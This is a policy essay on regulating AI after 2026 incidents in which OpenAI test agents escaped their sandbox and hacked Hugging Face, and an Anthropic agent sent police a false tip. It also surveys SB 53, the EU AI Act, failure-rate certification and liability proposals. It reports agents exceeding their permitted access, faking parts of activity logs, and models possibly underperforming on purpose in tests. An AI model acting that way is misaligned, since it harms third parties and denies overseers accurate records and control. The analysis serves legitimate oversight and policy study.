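| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident; it fixes the faults it knows about, and testing later resumes |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it makes the connection to Hugging Face |
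| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

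OpenAI said in July that its own security team had discovered the activity. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters sources who said the company did not know what had happened until the attack was over. OpenAI's later timeline is consistent with both accounts. Its alert was internal but came three days after Hugging Face's announcement, so Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did.

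OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the research model and delayed some of its largest training runs.

### The duties in force

SB 53 required OpenAI to publish and follow a safety framework that addressed, among other things, catastrophic risks from internal use. OpenAI had published a framework in May, but whether the company followed it is unresolved. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over its safeguards under laws other than SB 53.

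Following the framework would have prevented the intrusion only if the framework had included the missing precaution. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of models in many training runs and of most coding agents that its staff used, but it did not run them on these hacking tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate what monitoring would have achieved at the time, because OpenAI improved it after studying the incident. Monitoring the tests was still practical because, unlike restoring all the usual safeguards, it would not have defeated part of their purpose. SB 53 let OpenAI decide whether to commit to such monitoring.

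The duty to publish risk assessments did not apply to the research model because that duty begins when a developer deploys a model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party. OpenAI was assessing the model anyway, and the harm happened during the assessment. A law that required a two-week hacking test without specifying how to contain it would have required the activity that led to this break-in. An OpenAI representative told California legislators that the lesson was safer testing, not less testing. That seems right, but it means that a law requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities should also require them to contain the tests.

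OpenAI was also required to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of internal risks, normally every three months. It is unclear whether it did. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of a hearing on 10 August, records Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asking whether any reports had arrived through the state's portal. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, did not answer directly. Bauer-Kahan had said earlier that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

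A quarterly summary would probably have come too late anyway. OpenAI dates the first message on the board to 12 May, and the agents obtained Hugging Face credentials 59 days later, so both events could have fallen between two summaries. Even if a summary had been prompt and candid, SB 53 gives the office that receives it no power to stop a test.

### Why SB 53 required no incident report

Snow told the hearing that the intrusion did not meet the threshold for a report. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death or injury, and breaking into a company's servers is not enough.

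The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered whether the intrusion met its three conditions:

- **Deception:** This was uncertain, because OpenAI had not revealed whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Outside a test designed to produce the deception:** The agents arguably met this condition, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on a set task.
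- **Materially increased catastrophic risk:** This was the hardest to establish, because the intrusion caused limited financial damage and no physical injury.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports with less qualification that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the law's text, which excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself.

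The case for a mandatory report grew stronger in August. Mission Local reports that METR found agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that current models could cause a loss of control. But OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so SB 53's 15-day deadline would have required it to decide by 4 August whether these conditions were met, three weeks before the technical report was ready. As Arnold and Llerena argue, officials need incident reports to find out whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, so the law should not require developers to establish this first.

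The legislature chose this narrow definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists amendments that addressed opponents' concerns by limiting some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Other amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the bill as weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so their laws would have the same gap.

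A broader definition would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the day after it made the connection. OpenAI's voluntary account also contains far more than the required report, which has to include only a date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

The law's definition mattered more in May. If it had covered models that escape their controls without hurting anyone, OpenAI's observations late that month could have led to a report by mid-June, about four weeks before the intrusion. The report might have prompted officials to ask what OpenAI was doing about the problem, but it would not have forced the company to stop.

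### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Mission Local, SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, maintain a way to shut the models down, and have yearly outside audits. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

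He is probably right about reporting. The final text of SB 1047 covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could have disputed whether the intrusion increased that risk, but it would have had fewer conditions to rely on than under SB 53.

SB 1047 would have been less likely to prevent the intrusion. OpenAI was already testing the model's dangerous abilities and could stop the tests once it understood what was happening. An audit had the best chance of helping, because an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitors did not cover its hacking tests. But the auditor would have had to look at internal tests before July. Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the bill would at least have let California start developing audits and required companies to take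 further precautions against a loss of control.

Newsom argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security". The Hugging Face case illustrates this poorly because one of OpenAI's most capable models drove the attack. Some of Anthropic's incidents fit his argument better.

### Anthropic's incidents and the White House order

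After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs. An Anthropic manager told the August hearing that the company had found three cases in which its models got into real organisations' systems. An outside firm had left the tests connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told they had no access. Anthropic halted the tests and notified the organisations.

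In October, Anthropic disclosed two further incidents involving what it called a "non-frontier research agent". Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that the agent tried to fill in US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither incident had much effect, because the applications were incomplete and the police system marked the tip as spam. But Anthropic didn't tell the governments concerned until months after the incidents, apparently because it had only just found them in old logs.

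If the underlying model was below SB 53's computing threshold, the law would not have required a report even if these incidents had caused injury. It only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models.

The White House responded by ordering Anthropic and other frontier companies to disclose any known "rogue AI" incidents immediately and to help the affected organisations repair any damage. Kahn calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI companies. As he describes it, the order is broader than SB 53 because it does not depend on death, injury or $1 billion in losses. But it covers only known incidents, so a company that never searches its logs has nothing to disclose. Anthropic itself appears to have learned of its incidents only by looking back. Reporting requirements therefore work much better when companies are also required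 to monitor for incidents.

### Four ways a process duty can fail

The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents help to separate four problems that need different remedies:

1. The duty covers the wrong activity.
2. The company does not carry out the duty.
3. The company carries it out and finds nothing.
4. The company finds the danger, but nothing obliges anyone to act.

There is strong evidence that the duties covered the wrong activity. SB 53 required risk assessments at release, but the model was never going to be released. The useful warning also came before the serious harm that triggers an incident report under the law. OpenAI's own monitoring had a similar gap. Legislators can extend these duties to internal testing, but they would find it harder to specify every useful step. For example, few regulators would have thought to require developers to teach agents to give up on impossible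 tasks, which might have helped as much as any formal assessment. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

A team at OpenAI saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signs. Poor internal communication was part of the failure, but no law required the team to notify anyone outside the company, or required OpenAI to keep the tests closed until it had explained what the team saw.

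OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The pause rule is still a process standard, but it attaches a consequence to a finding, which SB 53 does not.

No one has yet proven that OpenAI failed to carry out a legal duty. METR and Redwood Research published an independent review on the same day as OpenAI's technical report, but they had agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated the problem. Mission Local reports that they could study the period from 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) reports 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warnings in May. The attorney general may obtain the missing evidence through his lawsuit.

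OpenAI says it had tested and validated the isolated environment, but the testing seems to have missed flaws that nobody knew about, and the agents then exploited them. These flaws explain how the agents could escape, but they explain the July intrusion less well, because OpenAI's staff had already seen agents reach the internet in May.

### What the logs and reviews achieved

The procedures were still useful despite these failures. OpenAI could reconstruct two months of activity because it had kept records of what its agents did and wrote. Its report then led Anthropic to search its own logs, where it found three intrusions that might otherwise have stayed hidden. The companies also changed their testing as a result. An outcome standard would have made it clear that breaking into Hugging Face was unacceptable, but it would not by itself have shown engineers what went wrong.

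The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* defends SB 53 as a "critical first step" that will produce evidence for later laws. That argument is sound, but companies volunteered most of the evidence in this case. Voluntary disclosure is also incomplete. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not announced.

Competition gives companies a reason to stay silent. Arnold and Llerena point out that developers who volunteer information face more scrutiny than those who don't. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI. A rival that had the same problem but didn't announce it could have carried on as before. Mandatory reporting would reduce this disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena suggest allowing companies to combine and anonymise some reports, so that officials learn about new dangers without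 punishing the companies that looked hardest for them.

### OpenAI's call for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and stronger security throughout development.

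Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these rules could protect OpenAI from competition by imposing costs on smaller developers. OpenAI made a similar argument against state rules in 2025, writing to Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". OpenAI now says its own new safeguards have caused great cost and delay.

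The charge is weaker if the new duties keep SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, because start-ups would be exempt and the cost would fall mainly on OpenAI's largest rivals. OpenAI would still benefit, since it already pays for monitoring that some of those rivals may lack. But any careful company benefits from a common rule in this way. Kimura accepts that the proposal could both help OpenAI and be necessary for safety.

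The proposal would close the gap in coverage by requiring monitoring of tests like the one that led to the intrusion. But as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, the proposal does not specify what a developer must do when a monitor finds something. OpenAI already had a warning in May and kept testing. AB 1, a bill Bauer-Kahan introduced in December, would go further by letting the state order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek. The state could use that power in time only if the developer, or an evaluator working inside the company, told it about the danger.

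## The EU AI Act: who decides how much risk is acceptable

The European Union already has some of the powers that AB 1 would give California. Its AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI in all sectors, lets the European Commission inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The Act also comes closer than SB 53 to requiring a result. Some systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and developers who follow the Act's code of practice commit to keeping the most serious risks "acceptable". But neither the Act nor the code defines these words with a number, so developers largely decide what they mean.

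### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The Act imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, which could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, the developer must set up a risk management process, check the quality of its data, provide for human oversight and write extensive technical documentation. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that in most cases the developer then assesses its own compliance.

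General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules. Their developers must document training and testing, and inform the companies that build products on the models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, must also evaluate those models, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents. The threshold for this category is 10²⁵ computing operations (Levy and Perl, 2026, *Bounding the Black Box*), a tenth of the threshold in SB 53.

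Most of these are process standards. The clearest exception is Article 15, an outcome standard that requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". However, the Act does not define "appropriate".

### Technical standards and the Code of Practice

EU product laws usually state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so regulators assume it has met the corresponding legal duty. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that this approach has worked in many traditional industries. For AI, they expect the standard on accuracy to explain how to choose, measure and document a metric, but not what score is good enough. Developers could then, in practice, meet a duty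 to achieve a result by following a procedure.

The Commission has not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models. It refers developers to the voluntary Code of Practice. Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers of models with systemic risk are to write a safety framework, set out in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and proceed only if it is. But developers propose the criteria for acceptable risk themselves, as OpenAI does in its framework.

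Following the Code does not bring a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Commission could therefore conclude that a developer had accepted too much risk even if it had followed the Code, but the Commission would need its own view of how much risk is acceptable.

### Delays and enforcement in late 2026

The duties for many high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the EU postponed the duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that law took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun. They now begin in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own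 safety rules. The first harmonised standard, published in October 2026, covers quality management, or how a company organises its work.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU only gave itself more time. The delay also leaves open what "appropriate" accuracy means.

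Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion. In the earlier example, a developer gained $25 million by skipping a two-week hacking test. A $1.5 billion fine would deter it even if the chance of detection were only 2%, and any rival selling in Europe would face the same penalty. But the Act does not name that test, so the Commission would first have to show that the developer's evaluation was inadequate.

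The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their specific duties. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing.

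In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

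The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether it covers a model that escapes from a test. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some legal experts question this. If those experts are right, the Act has much the same gap as SB 53.

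### The value judgements in an accuracy score

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that accuracy is partly a value judgement, and illustrate this with an app that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. One such app claimed 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is rare, a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease, a developer might choose among these settings:

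| | Flags many moles | Flags few moles | Always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 190 | 150 | 0 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The most accurate program is useless, and the least accurate finds the most cancers. Choosing between the first two programs means deciding whether finding 40 more cancers justifies alarming 4,500 more healthy people. Anyone who chooses by accuracy makes that decision implicitly, because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

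The paper identifies four choices of this kind: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and where to set the pass mark. The choice of data matters because melanoma can look different in different populations. If the test data include few Black women, a good overall score may hide poor results for them. The pass mark depends on how people will use the app. An app that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should probably do better than the dermatologist, while one that only supplements visits to a family doctor could be useful with a lower score.

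The Act requires developers to justify their metrics and report accuracy for relevant groups. This helps a regulator find a questionable choice, but the regulator still has no agreed level to compare it with.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, object that the Act is too detailed about process. A regulator can confirm that a developer ran tests and completed its documents without judging the quality of either. Whether these steps improve safety depends on how well legislators predicted which ones would be needed. Reed and colleagues think the Act covers too much, because a procedure that suits credit scoring may be wrong for moderating online content, and also too little, because its strictest duties missed dangers that few people expected in 2024, such as the mass production of deepfakes.

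The EU has since responded to part of that last complaint. The 2026 amendments banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from December. Legislators can therefore close a gap, though this one took them two years.

Businesses that use high-risk systems also have duties. Reed and colleagues describe most of these as duties of care, because a business must have competent staff and monitor the system but does not have to guarantee that nobody will be harmed. However, the duty to suspend a system is absolute once the business has reason to think it poses a risk.

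These two criticisms are compatible. The Act specifies many of the steps but is vague about the required result, so a developer can have a lot of paperwork and still decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

### Residual risk in company frameworks

Developers could make up for the Act's vagueness by stating how much risk they accept. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed frameworks published up to March 2025 by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that no company stated the residual risk it considered acceptable or planned to quantify it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay in a series whose authors express their own views.

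They want companies to estimate the total risk to society, including the chance of missing a dangerous ability and the chance that safeguards fail, and to stop when that risk exceeds the expected benefits. In a hypothetical case, a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability, tests miss such an ability 10% of the time, and safeguards fail 5% of the time when the tests find it. The chance that the model has a dangerous ability without working safeguards is then 2.9%, of which 2 percentage points come from abilities the tests miss. The developer could truthfully say that it protects against every danger it detects without telling readers about most of the remaining risk.

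The essay's best example concerns highly persuasive AI. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that it recognised the danger but did not understand it well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman and colleagues reply that a low estimate of the risk would have justified leaving it out, but a lack of understanding does not. Companies in established industries assume they have missed something and allow for it.

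The essay argues that even if any number would be little more than a guess, it could still express uncertainty, and publishing it would let others challenge it. An invented figure could reassure people more than it should. But a company that releases a model has already judged the risk low enough, and a published estimate would at least show what that judgement was.

Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid numerical estimates of risk because honest ones would alarm investors and politicians. They offer little direct evidence of this motive, and the companies may instead not know how to make a good estimate. In either case, competition would discourage companies from disclosing their estimates, as it does with incidents, unless a law required every developer to do so.

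Companies have changed their frameworks since the essay's review. Anthropic must now justify the remaining risk in its risk reports. This addresses part of the criticism but does not commit the company to a maximum level of risk.

### A maximum failure rate set by a public body

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority, rather than the developer, make this decision. The authority would set δ (delta), the highest acceptable failure rate for a particular use, and ε (epsilon), the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. Before selling the system, the developer would have to show statistically that the system's failure rate was no higher than δ. Anyone could repeat the test, and a failure rate above δ would invalidate the certificate. A document describing the developer's procedures contains no comparable claim that a test could disprove.

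The authority would have to make its value judgement in public. Levy and Perl compare this to a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents in return for faster travel. The authority's limit on risk would also bind every competitor, though the companies would still have a strong incentive to lobby for a lenient one.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform thresholds cannot work across all high-risk uses. Levy and Perl's proposal partly answers this objection, because δ could differ between a melanoma app and a car's emergency brakes. The objection is stronger for general-purpose models, since an authority would have to set limits for thousands of uses, including some that nobody has thought of.

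Using emergency braking as their example, Levy and Perl suggest dividing the permitted risk among conditions according to how often they occur. Suppose the limit is one failure in 10,000 braking decisions, and glare affects 10% of decisions. If the system fails 5 times in 10,000 decisions with glare and 0.4 times in 10,000 in other conditions, its overall rate is 0.86 in 10,000 (10% of 5 plus 90% of 0.4), so it passes. If a driver lived where glare affected 25% of decisions, the rate would be 1.55 in 10,000 and the same system would fail. The certificate's reliability therefore depends on the accuracy of the authority's assumptions about use.

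### How many trials a limit requires

A regulator can calculate roughly how much testing a limit would need. If a system fails at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a failure, the regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Time at one trial per second |
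|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | About 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About 95 years |

A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to meet the first limit.

Software makes it more practical to run many trials. A developer could run 1,000 copies of a model at once and finish 3 billion trials in about 35 days. But the developer would also have to check 3 billion answers. If an automatic checker missed half the failures, the upper bound would double to 6/*n*.

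The developer must also report every attempt. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. If the developer could run the whole test 20 times and submit only the best result, it would have a 64% chance of passing. Even an outcome standard therefore needs some process rules, such as requiring developers to register each test in advance.

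Levy and Perl try to get more information from each trial with a different method. They make small changes to an input, such as adding noise to a picture, and record how confident the system is in its leading wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, they can estimate how often the system would give a wrong answer, even if it gave none during the test. When the changes are typos in text given to a language model, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds.

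The estimates can still be close. In one language-model test, the method estimated that the model would still give the right answer after 94.44% of changes, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. However, that gap of 0.17 percentage points is 17 times a failure limit of 1 in 10,000.

The method uses Hoeffding's inequality to extend the result from individual inputs to a whole category. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence would then take about 150 million sampled inputs, even if none showed any risk of failure. This would make certification impractical for very low failure-rate limits. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is conservative and could make developers abandon systems that are safe enough.

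### Where counting failures breaks down

A numerical limit works best when failures are frequent, easy to recognise and similar in testing and use. A regulator could set one for missed melanomas, or for how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to ordinary users. It should consider the total number of uses as well as the rate, because a model that gives dangerous advice once in a million answers will do so about 1,000 times in a billion.

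The risk of a catastrophe is much harder to measure. A laboratory can measure how often a model gives a useful answer about a biological weapon, but not how often such answers lead to an attack, which depends on who asks, what else they know and whether the police stop them. The model is released once, and the effects depend on everyone who uses it, so 30,000 harmless conversations do not count as 30,000 trials of whether the release will cause a disaster.

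Attackers also undermine the calculation because they do not choose their requests at random. Suppose one wording in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A random test of 30,000 wordings would have about a 97% chance of missing it. An attacker would search for that wording, and once one attacker published it, others could succeed almost every time. Levy and Perl explicitly exclude malicious attacks and conditions outside the tested range from their certificate, so it leaves out much of what worries people about frontier models.

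The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Collman and colleagues expect highly capable models to be able to underperform deliberately on tests for dangerous abilities. More trials would not reveal this, just as repeating the laboratory test on a Volkswagen diesel would not have revealed its emissions on the road. Testers would need to make the trials indistinguishable from ordinary use, or find evidence inside the model.

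### Aviation's combination of targets and process rules

Levy and Perl take their model from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Nobody proves this through test flights, because the 3/*n* rule would require 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft.

Engineers can instead calculate part of a system's reliability from the reliability of its components. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Two copies of a program don't provide this protection because they contain the same mistakes. Aviation therefore adds a process standard for software, DO-178, which requires developers to document and trace their work throughout a program's life. The numerical target sets how reliable the function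 must be, and the process rules provide confidence in the software, whose reliability engineers cannot measure.

Software certified under DO-178 has a good safety record, though perhaps not as good as Levy and Perl suggest. They write that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of such software, but their source dates from 2011, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A certified process did not prevent those crashes, though whether they count as software failures depends on whether one blames the program or the design it carried out.

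An AI regulator could copy this combination by setting numerical limits for failures it can count and requiring safeguards, monitoring and secure testing for the rest. But aviation's process rules work partly because engineers can read a program and trace each part of it to a requirement. They cannot do this with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Process rules therefore provide less assurance for AI than DO-178 does for aircraft software, and the regulator would be relying on them for the rare and severe failures that testing cannot measure.

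## Strict liability and a duty to prevent harm: the proposals of autumn 2026

Testing cannot show that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe, so a regulator would struggle to enforce a limit on that risk before release. An outcome standard would instead take effect when something goes wrong. In autumn 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, US senators called for developers to pay for such damage, and a House of Commons committee suggested a legal duty to prevent harm.

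### The Senate proposal

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, quotes the principle Hawley wanted to apply, "if you break it, you pay for it". That principle is strict liability, but the bill he was preparing with Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, would set a less demanding standard.

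The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) gives the fullest account of its terms in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. An operator (whoever runs the agent) would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

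A developer could therefore defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable. It could also argue that it had no reason to think its agent could hack, but this would be difficult for a company that tests for that ability. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face, so a case under this bill would probably have depended on whether OpenAI should have monitored the tests. That question is close to one of negligence, and a court would again have to examine the developer's process.

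Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a narrower test, under which companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that carelessly overlooked the danger might not be liable. Reports also differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported a day later that they had announced plans to do so.

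Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to go further. Liu reports that Ohm favoured strict liability for cases in which an agent injures or kills someone or damages critical infrastructure. He also suggested letting victims sue developers and deployers under the hacking law, according to LaCasse. Ohm thought existing negligence and product liability law might cover some of these cases, but only after years of confusing litigation. Criminal law is less suited to these cases, because it traditionally requires proof of human intent and an agent may attack a company that no human chose as a target.

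Hawley had already proposed a broader civil law with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). That would defeat OpenAI's argument in the Florida lawsuits that ChatGPT is not a product. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan, who also co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, proposed a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A robbed bank that had never dealt with the developer would be one such third party.

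The White House preferred a commitment that AI executives signed the day before the hearing, which President Trump called "morally binding". Under the commitment, as quoted by Roll Call, every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It also lists controls and audits that companies should adopt, so it amounts to a set of process standards with no legal penalty for breaking them.

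### The Commons committee's duty to prevent harm

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the British proposal in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to stop a dangerous release. It wrote that five approaches "may be necessary" together: "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm", targeted rules for known risks, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

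The duty would fall on developers, but the committee's summary does not specify which harms it would cover or whether a developer that had taken every reasonable step would have a defence. Read literally, the duty is absolute, but a duty with limits seems more likely because an absolute one would leave no acceptable risk to define. The first of the ten gaps is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and the committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept.

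British law has often limited duties of this kind. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect people from risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it can prove it had "adequate procedures" to prevent this. If Parliament used similar wording for AI, a court deciding whether a developer was liable for harm would have to examine the developer's testing and monitoring.

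The duty would still differ from ordinary negligence, because both British laws make the defendant prove that it did enough. If a thief used a model to rob a bank and the developer had no record of testing it for hacking, the missing record would normally make it harder for the bank to prove negligence. Under the duty, it would make it harder for the developer to defend itself, so developers would gain less by not looking for problems. An absolute duty would go further, since even perfect records would not excuse the developer.

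The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, had recommended a process standard two months earlier. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's recommendations would put due diligence duties on both developers and the organisations that use their systems.

The government has so far moved towards process standards too. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles in reply to a question from Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, lists human control at every level, transparency with rapid incident reports, independent verification, and using AI for good. None is a duty to prevent harm. Byrne's committee also acknowledged that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United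 States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain would probably have to apply the duty to companies that offer models to British users.

### The economic case for strict liability

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $3 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm falls from $10 million to $5 million, so society gains $5 million at a cost of $3 million. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes saves the same $5 million in expected payments, so it will take the precaution without being told to.

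A developer under strict liability will also take precautions that nobody outside the company knows about. If an engineer finds a $200,000 change to the training method that would reduce the expected harm by another $1 million, the developer gains by making it. A regulator could not have required the change, and a plaintiff in a negligence case might never discover that it was possible.

Strict liability also affects whether a developer releases a model at all. After the $3 million precaution, $5 million of expected harm remains. Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care pays for none of that harm, so it would release a model that brought in only $4 million of profit. Under strict liability, releasing the model would lose the developer $1 million on average, so it would withhold it. That is the right decision if the profit reflects the model's full value. But if customers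 gained another $3 million beyond what they paid, the total benefit would be $7 million, and strict liability would prevent a release that left society $2 million better off after the expected harm. Strict liability is most likely to deter useful products when the developer captures little of the benefit.

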